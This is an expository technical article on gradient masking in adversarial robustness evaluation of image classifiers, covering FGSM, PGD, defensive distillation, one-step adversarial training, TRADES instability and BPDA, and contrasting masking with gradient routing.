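# Gradient masking in adversarial robustness evaluation, and how it differs from gradient routing

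## Gradients in training and in attack

Gradient masking occurs when a machine-learning model gives an attacker no useful gradient. A gradient is a list of derivatives that measure how fast the model's error changes as each number increases, where the numbers are either those in an input or the adjustable ones inside the model. Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow gradients, so they fail against a model with masked gradients. The model then looks robust, although small changes to its inputs would still cause errors, and a tester who relies on these attacks will overstate its security.

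Gradient routing is a training method in which engineers block selected gradient updates so that certain data, such as texts on virology, change only one part of a neural network. They can later delete that part. Gradient routing and gradient masking depend on the same calculus, and papers on routing also use the phrase "masking gradients", so a reader who sees the phrase without context can easily confuse the two.

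### Two gradients of one loss

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a probability for each possible label. These probabilities depend on a large set of parameters $\theta$, also called weights. Training uses a loss $L(x, y; \theta)$, which measures how wrong the probabilities are when the correct label is $y$. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to $y$. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

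Training holds the data fixed and changes the parameters. The parameter gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(x, y; \theta),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, and in practice the gradient is an average over a batch of examples. An attacker on a finished model holds the parameters fixed and changes the input. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel, and the attacker climbs it to make the loss larger.

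Backpropagation computes both gradients. A network, however large, is a composition of elementary operations with known derivatives, which the chain rule combines into the derivative of the whole. The program first runs the network forwards and then works backwards from the loss. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) point out in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the inputs.

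A network with one input and two weights is enough to see this. Let it compute $h = wx$ and then $p = vh$, and let the loss be $(p - y)^2$. With $x = 2$, $w = 3$, $v = 0.5$ and $y = 1$, the forward pass gives $h = 6$, $p = 3$ and a loss of 4. Going backwards, the derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ is $2(p - y) = 4$, and the rest follows by multiplication:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 4h = 24, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 4 \cdot v \cdot x = 4, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = 4 \cdot v \cdot w = 6.$$

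Training would lower both weights, while an attacker would raise $x$. The derivatives for $w$ and $x$ both contain the factor $v$, the local derivative of $p$ with respect to $h$. If software computed that factor as zero, or with the wrong sign, both derivatives would have the same error.

A stop-gradient passes a value forward unchanged but deliberately sends no gradient back. The documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, illustrates it with the function $x^2$ at $x = 3$. The value is 9 with or without the stop-gradient, but the derivative falls from 6 to 0 because JAX now treats $x$ as a constant. In PyTorch, another widely used library, the same operation is called "detach", as *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) notes.

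Applying a stop-gradient to $h$ in the small network leaves the prediction at 3 and the loss at 4. The derivative for $v$ is still 24, since $v$ enters the calculation after the stop, but the derivatives for $w$ and $x$ become zero. Training therefore does not change $w$, which is the effect that gradient routing exploits. The zero for $x$ does not describe how $x$ affects the loss, because raising $x$ from 2 to 2.1 still raises the loss from 4 to about 4.6. An attacker who trusted the computed gradient would conclude that changing the input had no effect on the loss.

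### Adversarial examples and how to search for them

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered input $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ but that the model gives a label different from the true label of $x$. Without a limit on distance, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog. Two common measures of distance are the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. A typical $\ell_\infty$ limit for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 256.

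In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the harm done by such small changes to the large number of pixels. Take a model that computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker can raise the sum by $\epsilon m n$ by increasing each pixel that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and decreasing each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Doubling the number of pixels doubles the effect, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

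That argument leads directly to their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a small change $\delta$, the loss is roughly $L(x, y; \theta) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$, this expression is largest when every pixel moves the full distance $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)\big).$$

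The attack requires one backward pass. It was tested on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The approximation is exact for this model, and FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of its FGSM examples.

A single step goes astray where the loss curves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

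$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y; \theta))\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is a projection that moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the projection clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Despite its name, projected gradient descent (PGD) ascends the loss, which is equivalent to descending the negative loss. Testers usually run PGD several times from random starting points near $x$ and keep the best result.

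Both updates use only the sign of each gradient entry, so even a tiny gradient can give a useful step. But an entry of exactly zero gives no step, and one with the wrong sign gives a step in the wrong direction.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence. Their objective contains both gradients at once:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(x + \delta, y; \theta) \Big].$$

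Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum, the attacker's problem, with input gradients. It then approximates the outer minimum, the trainer's problem, by ordinary training with parameter gradients computed on the attacked inputs. This works as intended only if PGD gets close to the inner maximum, and nobody can be certain that it does, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that there could be isolated higher peaks that PGD never reaches.

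### What the attacker knows

Any claim of robustness is relative to a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists the lack of a precise threat model among the flaws that can invalidate an evaluation. The perturbation limit specifies part of the attacker's capabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence, so they can compute input gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs to the model and observe the outputs.

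An attacker who lacks the target model's weights can't compute its gradients directly, but can use those of a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) collected a small set of inputs, had the target label them, and trained a substitute on those labels. They then repeatedly expanded the training set by shifting existing inputs in directions that changed the substitute's output and asking the target to label the results. Once the substitute was trained, they ran FGSM on it and sent the resulting images to the target. This is called a transfer attack, and it works because different models trained on the same task tend to share mistakes. With 800 queries and a simple linear substitute, they made a digit classifier hosted by Amazon mislabel 96.19% of their images and one hosted by Google mislabel 88.94%.

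A transfer attack never touches the target's own gradients, so hiding those gradients is no protection against it.

### Robust accuracy is an upper bound

Testers usually summarise an evaluation as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a given attack. The quantity that matters for security is the share it would classify correctly under every allowed perturbation. Any attack produces just one allowed perturbation per run, so

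$$\text{accuracy under the worst perturbation} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under the attack used}.$$

Suppose PGD defeats a model on 40 of 100 images. The model is not robust on those 40. For each of the other 60, either no adversarial example exists within the limit or one exists and the search missed it, and the test result is the same in both cases. Worst-case accuracy could therefore be 60% or anything below that. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry, in which one working attack is enough to refute a defence but a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

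A network's accuracy can vary widely between attacks even when its defence is sound. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 64% accuracy against black-box and transfer attacks but only 46% against white-box PGD. A tester who ran only the weaker attacks would have overstated its robustness by at least 18 percentage points.

Papernot and colleagues reported a case in which a black-box attack succeeded more often than a white-box one, even though an attacker with full access can do everything that an outsider can. They trained a network on FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.15$ and attacked it with $\epsilon = 0.3$. Examples computed from the network's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples transferred from a substitute model succeeded 38.54% of the time. Adversarial examples therefore existed, but the network's own gradients were a poor guide to them.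 When they trained with $\epsilon = 0.3$ instead, the success rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, which they read as real resistance to larger perturbations. That reading may be too generous, because the failure of two attacks does not show that others would fail.

### One phrase for two subjects

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in the same work, whose conference version appeared in 2017, for a category of defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training data and so has no gradient to follow. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI essay co-written by Goodfellow and Papernot, among others, explained the flaw with a thought experiment in which a classifier that reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" is modified to report only "airplane".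 A tiny change to the image now doesn't change the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the model still classifies as a cat any altered image that it classified as a cat before.

The essay also observed that some training methods mask gradients by accident. The term "gradient masking" then came to cover this effect in any model, whether or not its designers intended it. Athalye and colleagues then coined "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which a defence's design necessarily causes masking.

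The term "gradient masking" is also used in research on controlling what a network learns. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) has the subtitle "Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks". Its mask is an array of numbers, often zeros and ones, that multiplies gradients on the backward pass during training and leaves the forward pass unchanged. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) calls its variant Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) because it sets selected parameter gradients to zero. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) builds on both methods, but calls its own Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, which avoids the word "masking". All three methods restrict which weights learn from which data, and none is meant to hide an input gradient from an attacker.

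Some papers also use "gradient masking" more loosely, to mean freezing most of a model's weights during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Two examples are *From Parameters to Data* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026).

From here on, "gradient masking" alone means what it does in security research, which is that a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are not useful for finding them. "Gradient routing" means training with masks that depend on the data, and it includes SGTM despite that method's name.

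## Saturated outputs and misleading gradients learned in training

During training, a model can learn a function that masks its gradients, even when nobody has changed the code that computes them. Its outputs may saturate, meaning the model is so confident that its loss hardly changes near the input and the computed gradient rounds to zero. Or its loss may curve so sharply near the data that the gradient has an ordinary size but leads the attacker to the wrong place. Saturation is simpler and can be shown with a two-class model.

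### The same decisions with no gradient

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two classes, only the gap $g$ between the correct logit and the other one matters. The loss and its derivative are

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-g}), \qquad \frac{dL}{dg} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}.$$

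Suppose that $g$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, that it equals 2 for some image, and that an allowed perturbation can lower it by 3. The attacker can then reach a gap of $-1$, so an adversarial example exists. The derivative of the loss with respect to $g$ is about $-0.12$ at $g = 2$. By the chain rule, the gradient at each pixel is this derivative times the pixel's weight, and FGSM finds the adversarial example in one step.

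Multiplying both logits by 100 raises the gap to 200, and the attacker can bring it down to $-100$. The scaling doesn't change which logit is larger for any image, so the model makes the same decisions and has the same adversarial examples. But the derivative is now about $-e^{-200}$, or $-10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a zero. Every entry of the input gradient is then zero, so PGD started at the image does not move, and a tester would record the image as robust.

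Starting PGD from a random point nearby would probably not help. The exponential rounds to zero whenever the enlarged gap exceeds about 104, so the random start would have to lower the original gap from 2 to about 1.04. In an image of 784 pixels with weights of equal size, the effects of random changes to the pixels mostly cancel, so a typical start moves the gap by only about 0.06.

Dividing the logits by 100 before computing the loss restores the attack completely. Attackers can do this because they want an image that the model misclassifies and do not need to preserve the model's probabilities. They can also leave out the softmax and attack the difference between the two logits, since the derivative of that difference does not shrink as the model's confidence increases.

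### Defensive distillation

A well-known defence had almost exactly this flaw. Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one on the large one's probabilities. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the two networks the same size and used the procedure for security. They relied on a softmax with a temperature $T$:

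$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Defensive distillation trains a first network at a high softmax temperature, which makes its output probabilities more even, and records those probabilities for every training image. It then trains a second network at the same temperature to reproduce them. The temperature is set back to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

Papernot and colleagues designed defensive distillation to shrink the gradients that attackers use. For fixed logits, every derivative of the softmax output with respect to the input contains the factor $1/T$, so a higher temperature $T$ makes the output less sensitive to the input. They expected the network to stay insensitive after the temperature returned to 1, because the weights do not change, but described this as an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

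Their experiments seemed to support it. The attack changed at most 112 pixels, each by a large amount, to obtain a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network and 0.45% of the time against one distilled at $T = 100$. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Higher temperatures generally gave lower success rates, and distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 percentage points.

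Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients. The distilled network's average gradient was smaller than $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother model, but saturation would produce the same measurements. They also ran their networks in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision for numbers smaller than $10^{-40}$.

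The theory's weak point is its assumption that the logits stay fixed. During training, the second network must match its labels after its logits are divided by $T$, so it learns logits about $T$ times larger. At test time, they are no longer divided by $T$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed this by summing the absolute values of the logits for each image. The average sum was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$, a ratio close to the factor of 100 in the example above.

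Carlini and Wagner restored the division by $T$ in their attack, computing gradients through a softmax of $z/T$, and slightly simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The attack made the distilled network assign the chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner conceded that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. Even so, the results give little reason to think that distillation had protected the network.

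Rounding to zero does not explain every failed attack. One version of the original attack used the gradients of the logits, which do not vanish, and it failed too. It weighted all changes in the logits equally, although a logit that rises from $-100$ to $-90$ has practically no effect on the probabilities. Distillation enlarged these irrelevant changes, and the attack then rejected pixels that would have helped it. FGSM kept failing even after the division by $T$. Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but could not explain it.

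That longer work replaced the loss altogether. For a target label $t$ and logits $Z(x')$, the attacker minimises

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The function is positive while some other label scores higher than the target, and $\kappa$ sets how large the target's lead must be before the attack stops increasing it. The function contains no softmax, so it does not flatten when the model is confident. Attacks using it succeeded on every image tested, for both distilled and ordinary networks.

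A defence could also be useful if it forced the attacker to alter the image much more. Papernot and colleagues had reported that distillation raised the share of pixel values an attacker must change on MNIST from 1.55% to 14.08%. With the new attack, the average number of changed pixels rose only from 16 to 19 on MNIST and from 13 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The $\ell_2$ distance on CIFAR-10 rose more, from 0.33 to 0.60, so distillation may have had some effect there. On MNIST, however, Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation ($-0.05$) between temperature and the $\ell_2$ distance their attack needed.

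They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, setting $\kappa$ high so that this network would misclassify them with high confidence, and tested them on a distilled one. At $\kappa = 40$, nearly all of them transferred. Between two ordinary networks, $\kappa = 20$ was enough, so distillation did make transfer somewhat harder.

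### Zero gradients in models with no defence

Logits can become this large without any temperature. Even after a model classifies all its training examples correctly, enlarging the logits lowers the loss, so training on an easy task tends to keep enlarging them.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found an example in vote counting. They trained six models to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a paper ballot, and imagined an attacker at the printing firm who adds faint noise to empty bubbles so that the counting machine reads them as votes. None of the models had a defence. Nearly all the models were more than 99.9% accurate on clean images of plainly empty or filled bubbles.

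The team then ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images when trained only on clear bubbles. A small three-layer network had zero gradients for all the filled bubbles and none of the empty ones, and a linear model had no zero gradients. When the team added ambiguous marks to the training data, which made the task harder, the number of images with zero gradients for ResNet-20 fell from 1,000 to 179.

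To find the cause, Mahmood and colleagues worked through the last layer by hand for two similar images. The first had logits of 49.2 and $-48.6$, which give the wrong class a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-43}$. A 32-bit number can represent a value that small only with reduced precision, and some software and hardware replace it with zero. In their calculation it became zero, so the gradient vanished. The second image's logits differed by only 36.6, which gave the wrong class a probability of about $10^{-16}$ and left a usable gradient.

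They again fixed this by attacking the logits. An existing loss divides the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. They kept only the numerator because a ballot classifier has no third logit. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-20 under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the standard cross-entropy loss (the negative log probability of the correct label) and with the logit difference.

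| Training data | Loss used in the attack | Limit 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous marks added | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Ambiguous marks added | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

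The cross-entropy figures cannot be true measures of robustness. With a limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the whole image, which defeats any classifier that uses both labels. In the third row, accuracy rises as the limit grows, even though a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

The faulty test hid that the network trained with ambiguous marks had no robustness even at 4/255. The network trained on clear bubbles returned zero gradients for every image, yet the repaired attack still failed against it at 8/255, about the largest change that Mahmood and colleagues considered invisible on a screen. Zero gradients therefore make a test uninformative, but they do not prove that the model is weak at the limit tested.

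Even a fairly low success rate could change an election result. The team considered a race with a two-percentage-point margin in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. Under their assumptions about how voters react to a rejected ballot, an attack that works on 10% of the altered bubbles would reverse the result.

### One-step adversarial training

Changing the loss or rescaling the logits does not help when the gradient has a normal size but points in a misleading direction. A model can develop such gradients during adversarial training, which is meant to make it robust.

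PGD needs a forward and a backward pass for every step, so training against it takes a lot of computation. A faster method trains on examples from a single FGSM step. It minimises the loss at the point FGSM finds, on the assumption that this point is close to the worst one. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that two very different kinds of model satisfy this objective. One has a low loss everywhere within the allowed limit, while the other has a high loss somewhere within the limit but a loss surface that curves so that FGSM misses the high-loss points. Both are possible because the weights being trained also determine which point FGSM finds.

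A loss that depends on one pixel shows how this can happen. Let $\delta$ be the change to the pixel as a fraction of the allowed limit, so that it lies between $-1$ and 1, and let

$$L(\delta) = 0.1 + 0.2\,\delta + 1.5\,\delta^2 - 1.7\,\delta^3.$$

The slope at $\delta = 0$ is 0.2, so FGSM increases the pixel and lands on $\delta = 1$. The loss there is 0.1, the same as for the unchanged image, so training has almost nothing to correct. At $\delta = -1$ the loss is 3.1, so the model gives the correct label a probability of only about 4.5%. PGD with small steps from $\delta = 0$ also fails, because it climbs to a low peak near 0.65 and stops. But from any start below about $-0.06$, PGD would follow the slope to $\delta = -1$, so it would find the adversarial example from nearly half of all random starts.

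Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in a large network, a version of Inception v3 adversarially trained with a one-step attack similar to FGSM. Inception v3 classifies photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The adversarially trained version had an error rate of 22.0% on clean images and 26.6% under the one-step attack, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary Inception v3 under the same attack. It therefore appeared nearly immune, and earlier researchers had expected its robustness to hold against black-box attackers too.

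One-step adversarial examples computed on a different, undefended network raised the adversarially trained network's error rate to 36.3%. A small change to the white-box attack raised it to 64.8%. Tramèr and colleagues used half of the allowed perturbation for a step in a random direction and the other half for a single gradient step from the new point. Two successive gradient steps from the original image raised the error rate to only 58.3%. On the ordinary network, two gradient steps worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step (86.3% against 80.0%), as one would expect if its gradients were useful. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the adversarially trained network's gradient at the image was worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples.

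The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary one's, at 0.17 against 0.10, so saturation was not the reason. Training had changed their direction. The cosine similarity between the perturbations from a one-step and a multi-step attack, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. One-step examples computed on the trained network were also weaker against other models. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from the ordinary Inception v3. This difference shows that training had weakened the attack itself, because an attack that the network had only learned to resist should still have worked as well on other networks.

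This may also explain why transferred examples worked better than examples made with the target's own gradients in the substitute-model experiment of Papernot, Jha and colleagues, since the target had been trained on FGSM examples.

As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the training examples from other, fixed networks. The weights being trained have no influence on those examples, so training cannot weaken them. In one version of Inception v3, this lowered the error rate under the worst transferred attack from 40.8% to 33.4%. It also reduced the masking. In the network trained on its own one-step examples, a one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached. The new method raised that share to 18%, close to the 19% of an ordinary network. White-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, still succeeded about as often as before,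 so the better gradients made the network easier to test but did not make it robust to an attacker with full access.

Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, and it was more than 90% accurate against the attack used in training but 18.0% accurate against 20-step PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training sometimes works well for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then fails abruptly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure "catastrophic overfitting". Accuracy under PGD drops to 0% even on the training images, so the model has overfitted to the attack rather than merely memorised the images. As *SORA* (2026) notes, accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly at the same time, so a trainer who monitors only FGSM would think that training was going well.

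Missing this failure can leave a model with no robustness to attack. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a final accuracy under attack of 0.00% for plain FGSM training and 50.48% for training with ten-step PGD. *Fast is better than free* recommends measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images, which takes little compute, and stopping training when that accuracy collapses.

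Starting FGSM from a random point also helps, but only up to a certain perturbation size. At a limit of 16/255, random-start FGSM training gave 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* argues that random starts help because they make the perturbations shorter on average, and a straight-line approximation of the loss is more accurate over a short distance. As evidence, it reports that the collapse returns when the step size is too large, even with random starts. It disputes the hypothesis that random starts help by making the training attacks more varied.

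In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the collapse in an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a limit of 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and weights saved every 25 batches showed that most of the fall took only 75 batches. Between two sets of weights saved 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so by then FGSM was no longer moving images in a harmful direction.

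Some warning signs appeared, but not in figures that trainers usually record. The similarity between the two directions began to decline 200 to 300 batches before accuracy did. The model tended to fail first on images where its lead for the correct label was smallest, and a second network trained independently failed on them in a similar order.

Pan then asked why training does not correct the problem. Fast training methods often keep a running average of the weights, and here the averaged network was still robust after the current one had collapsed. Pan measured the training loss and robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. For the pairs of weights saved after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% in relative terms. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5%, and it was no lower at the collapsed end.

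This qualifies the account by Tramèr and colleagues, who showed that a model with misleading gradients can satisfy the one-step objective. Pan's measurements suggest that training exerts little pressure towards or away from such a model, whereas that result might imply that training favours it. The weights seem to drift out of the robust region because the loss does not keep them there. Under plain FGSM, however, Pan found that the drift had a persistent direction and eventually moved the average too, so there may be some weak pressure towards the collapsed state.

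After the collapse, accuracy under a weak attack, PGD with three steps of 2/255, rose to 86%, while PGD with ten steps defeated the model. Three such steps can move at most 6/255 from their starting point, which may explain part of the difference. Pan attributes it to saturation. Changes to the last layer can widen the gap between logits without altering any decision, and the gradient then shrinks exponentially, leaving a flat region where short attacks stall. If Pan is right, a collapsed network has both the large logits of defensive distillation and the misleading gradient directions that one-step training produces.

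Pan's remedy was to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images dropped too far. This works only if the average is still robust, so it failed with plain FGSM training. When Pan added a training loss designed to keep the average robust, the reset prevented the collapse in every run. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with the same loss had collapsed without the reset.

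### Overestimated robustness under TRADES

Training with a multi-step attack is safer, but it can still produce masked gradients. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that separates accuracy from stability. Its loss is

$$\text{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \text{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image, $f$ gives the model's probabilities and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The attack inside TRADES therefore looks for the perturbation that moves the model furthest from its own prediction on the clean image, and the correct label plays no part in the search. The number $\beta$ sets how much weight stability receives.

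Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network repeatedly on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and changed only the random seed. Accuracy in a normal run was 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, while in an unstable run it was 28.7% and 10.4%. Most of the gap in the unstable run came from the one AutoAttack component that uses no gradients, which cut accuracy to 12.2%. A gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient-based one by that much, and Li and colleagues concluded that the unstable model had masked gradients.

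The unstable run had the higher PGD score. Researchers commonly use PGD accuracy on held-out images to decide which version of a model to keep, as Li and colleagues did. A team that trained several networks and kept the one with the best PGD score could easily select the least robust one.

How often this happens depends heavily on the training settings. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its accuracy under the gradient-free attack by at least 8 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 256 images, all 10 runs were unstable at $\beta = 1$, 7 of 10 at $\beta = 3$, and none at $\beta = 6$. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, only 1 of 6 runs was unstable at $\beta = 1$, and none at higher values. Most of these experiments kept the learning rate constant. When the team lowered it in stages during training,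 none of three runs at $\beta = 3$ was unstable, but all three at $\beta = 1$ were. These results justify checking TRADES models with more than PGD, but they do not show that published TRADES results are generally wrong.

The onset resembles catastrophic overfitting. In some epochs of an unstable run, the model was more accurate on the attacked training images than on the clean ones, so the training attack was making the images easier to classify. The gradient of the KL term spiked in the batches where the trouble began, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. This suggests that the trouble comes from the KL term, which pulls the clean and attacked predictions together. Older defences called logit pairing did something similar, and researchers abandoned them after finding that they also gave inflated robustness scores.

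Unlike the collapse under FGSM, this one sometimes reversed without intervention. When it did, accuracy on clean training images dipped slightly and the signs of masking disappeared in the same epoch. Li and colleagues suggested that a difficult batch had caused an unusually large update, which moved the weights out of the problematic region. To reproduce this effect deliberately, they measured how far PGD's final points were from a peak of the loss after each epoch. If the distance was too large, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. On the seeds that had been unstable, average accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.5% under PGD and rose from 12.9% to 20.0% under AutoAttack.

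## Defences that break, randomise or lengthen the gradient computation

A model can learn to mask its gradients, as in one-step training, but a designer can also build the masking in. The designer may add a step that has no useful derivative (shattered gradients), one that changes at random on every run (stochastic gradients), or one that repeats a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows extremely large (vanishing or exploding gradients). Athalye and colleagues named these three types and gave a technique for recovering a useful gradient from each. They applied the techniques to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking.

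### Shattered gradients

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. Rounding removes most small perturbations, which is its purpose, but it also removes the gradient. If $g$ is the rounding and $f$ the classifier, the chain rule for one pixel gives

$$\frac{d}{dx} f(g(x)) = f'(g(x)) \cdot g'(x).$$

The derivative $g'(x)$ is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so the computed gradient is zero no matter how fragile the classifier is.

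Adversarial examples can exist despite the rounding. For example, a pixel with the value 0.53 rounds to 0.5, and a classifier might give the correct label as long as the rounded value is below 0.56. An attacker who can change the pixel by at most 0.031 can raise it to 0.561, which rounds to 0.6 and changes the label. PGD misses this adversarial example.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. A step that cleans images must leave normal images almost unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. This gives

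$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \Big|_{x = \hat{x}} \approx \nabla_u f(u) \Big|_{u = g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies that gradient to the unrounded one. In the example, the margin $0.56 - g(x)$ has a derivative of $-1$ with respect to the rounded value, so the attacker raises the pixel. Steps of 0.008 take it to 0.538, 0.546 and 0.554. The first two steps do not change the output, but the third takes the pixel past 0.55, so the rounded value jumps to 0.6.

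In code, the attacker can write the rounded value $g(x)$ as $x$ plus a stop-gradient applied to $g(x) - x$. This sum still equals $g(x)$, but its derivative is 1, so the stop-gradient restores an input gradient, although it usually removes one. Researchers had already used this method, called the straight-through estimator, to train networks that contain step functions.

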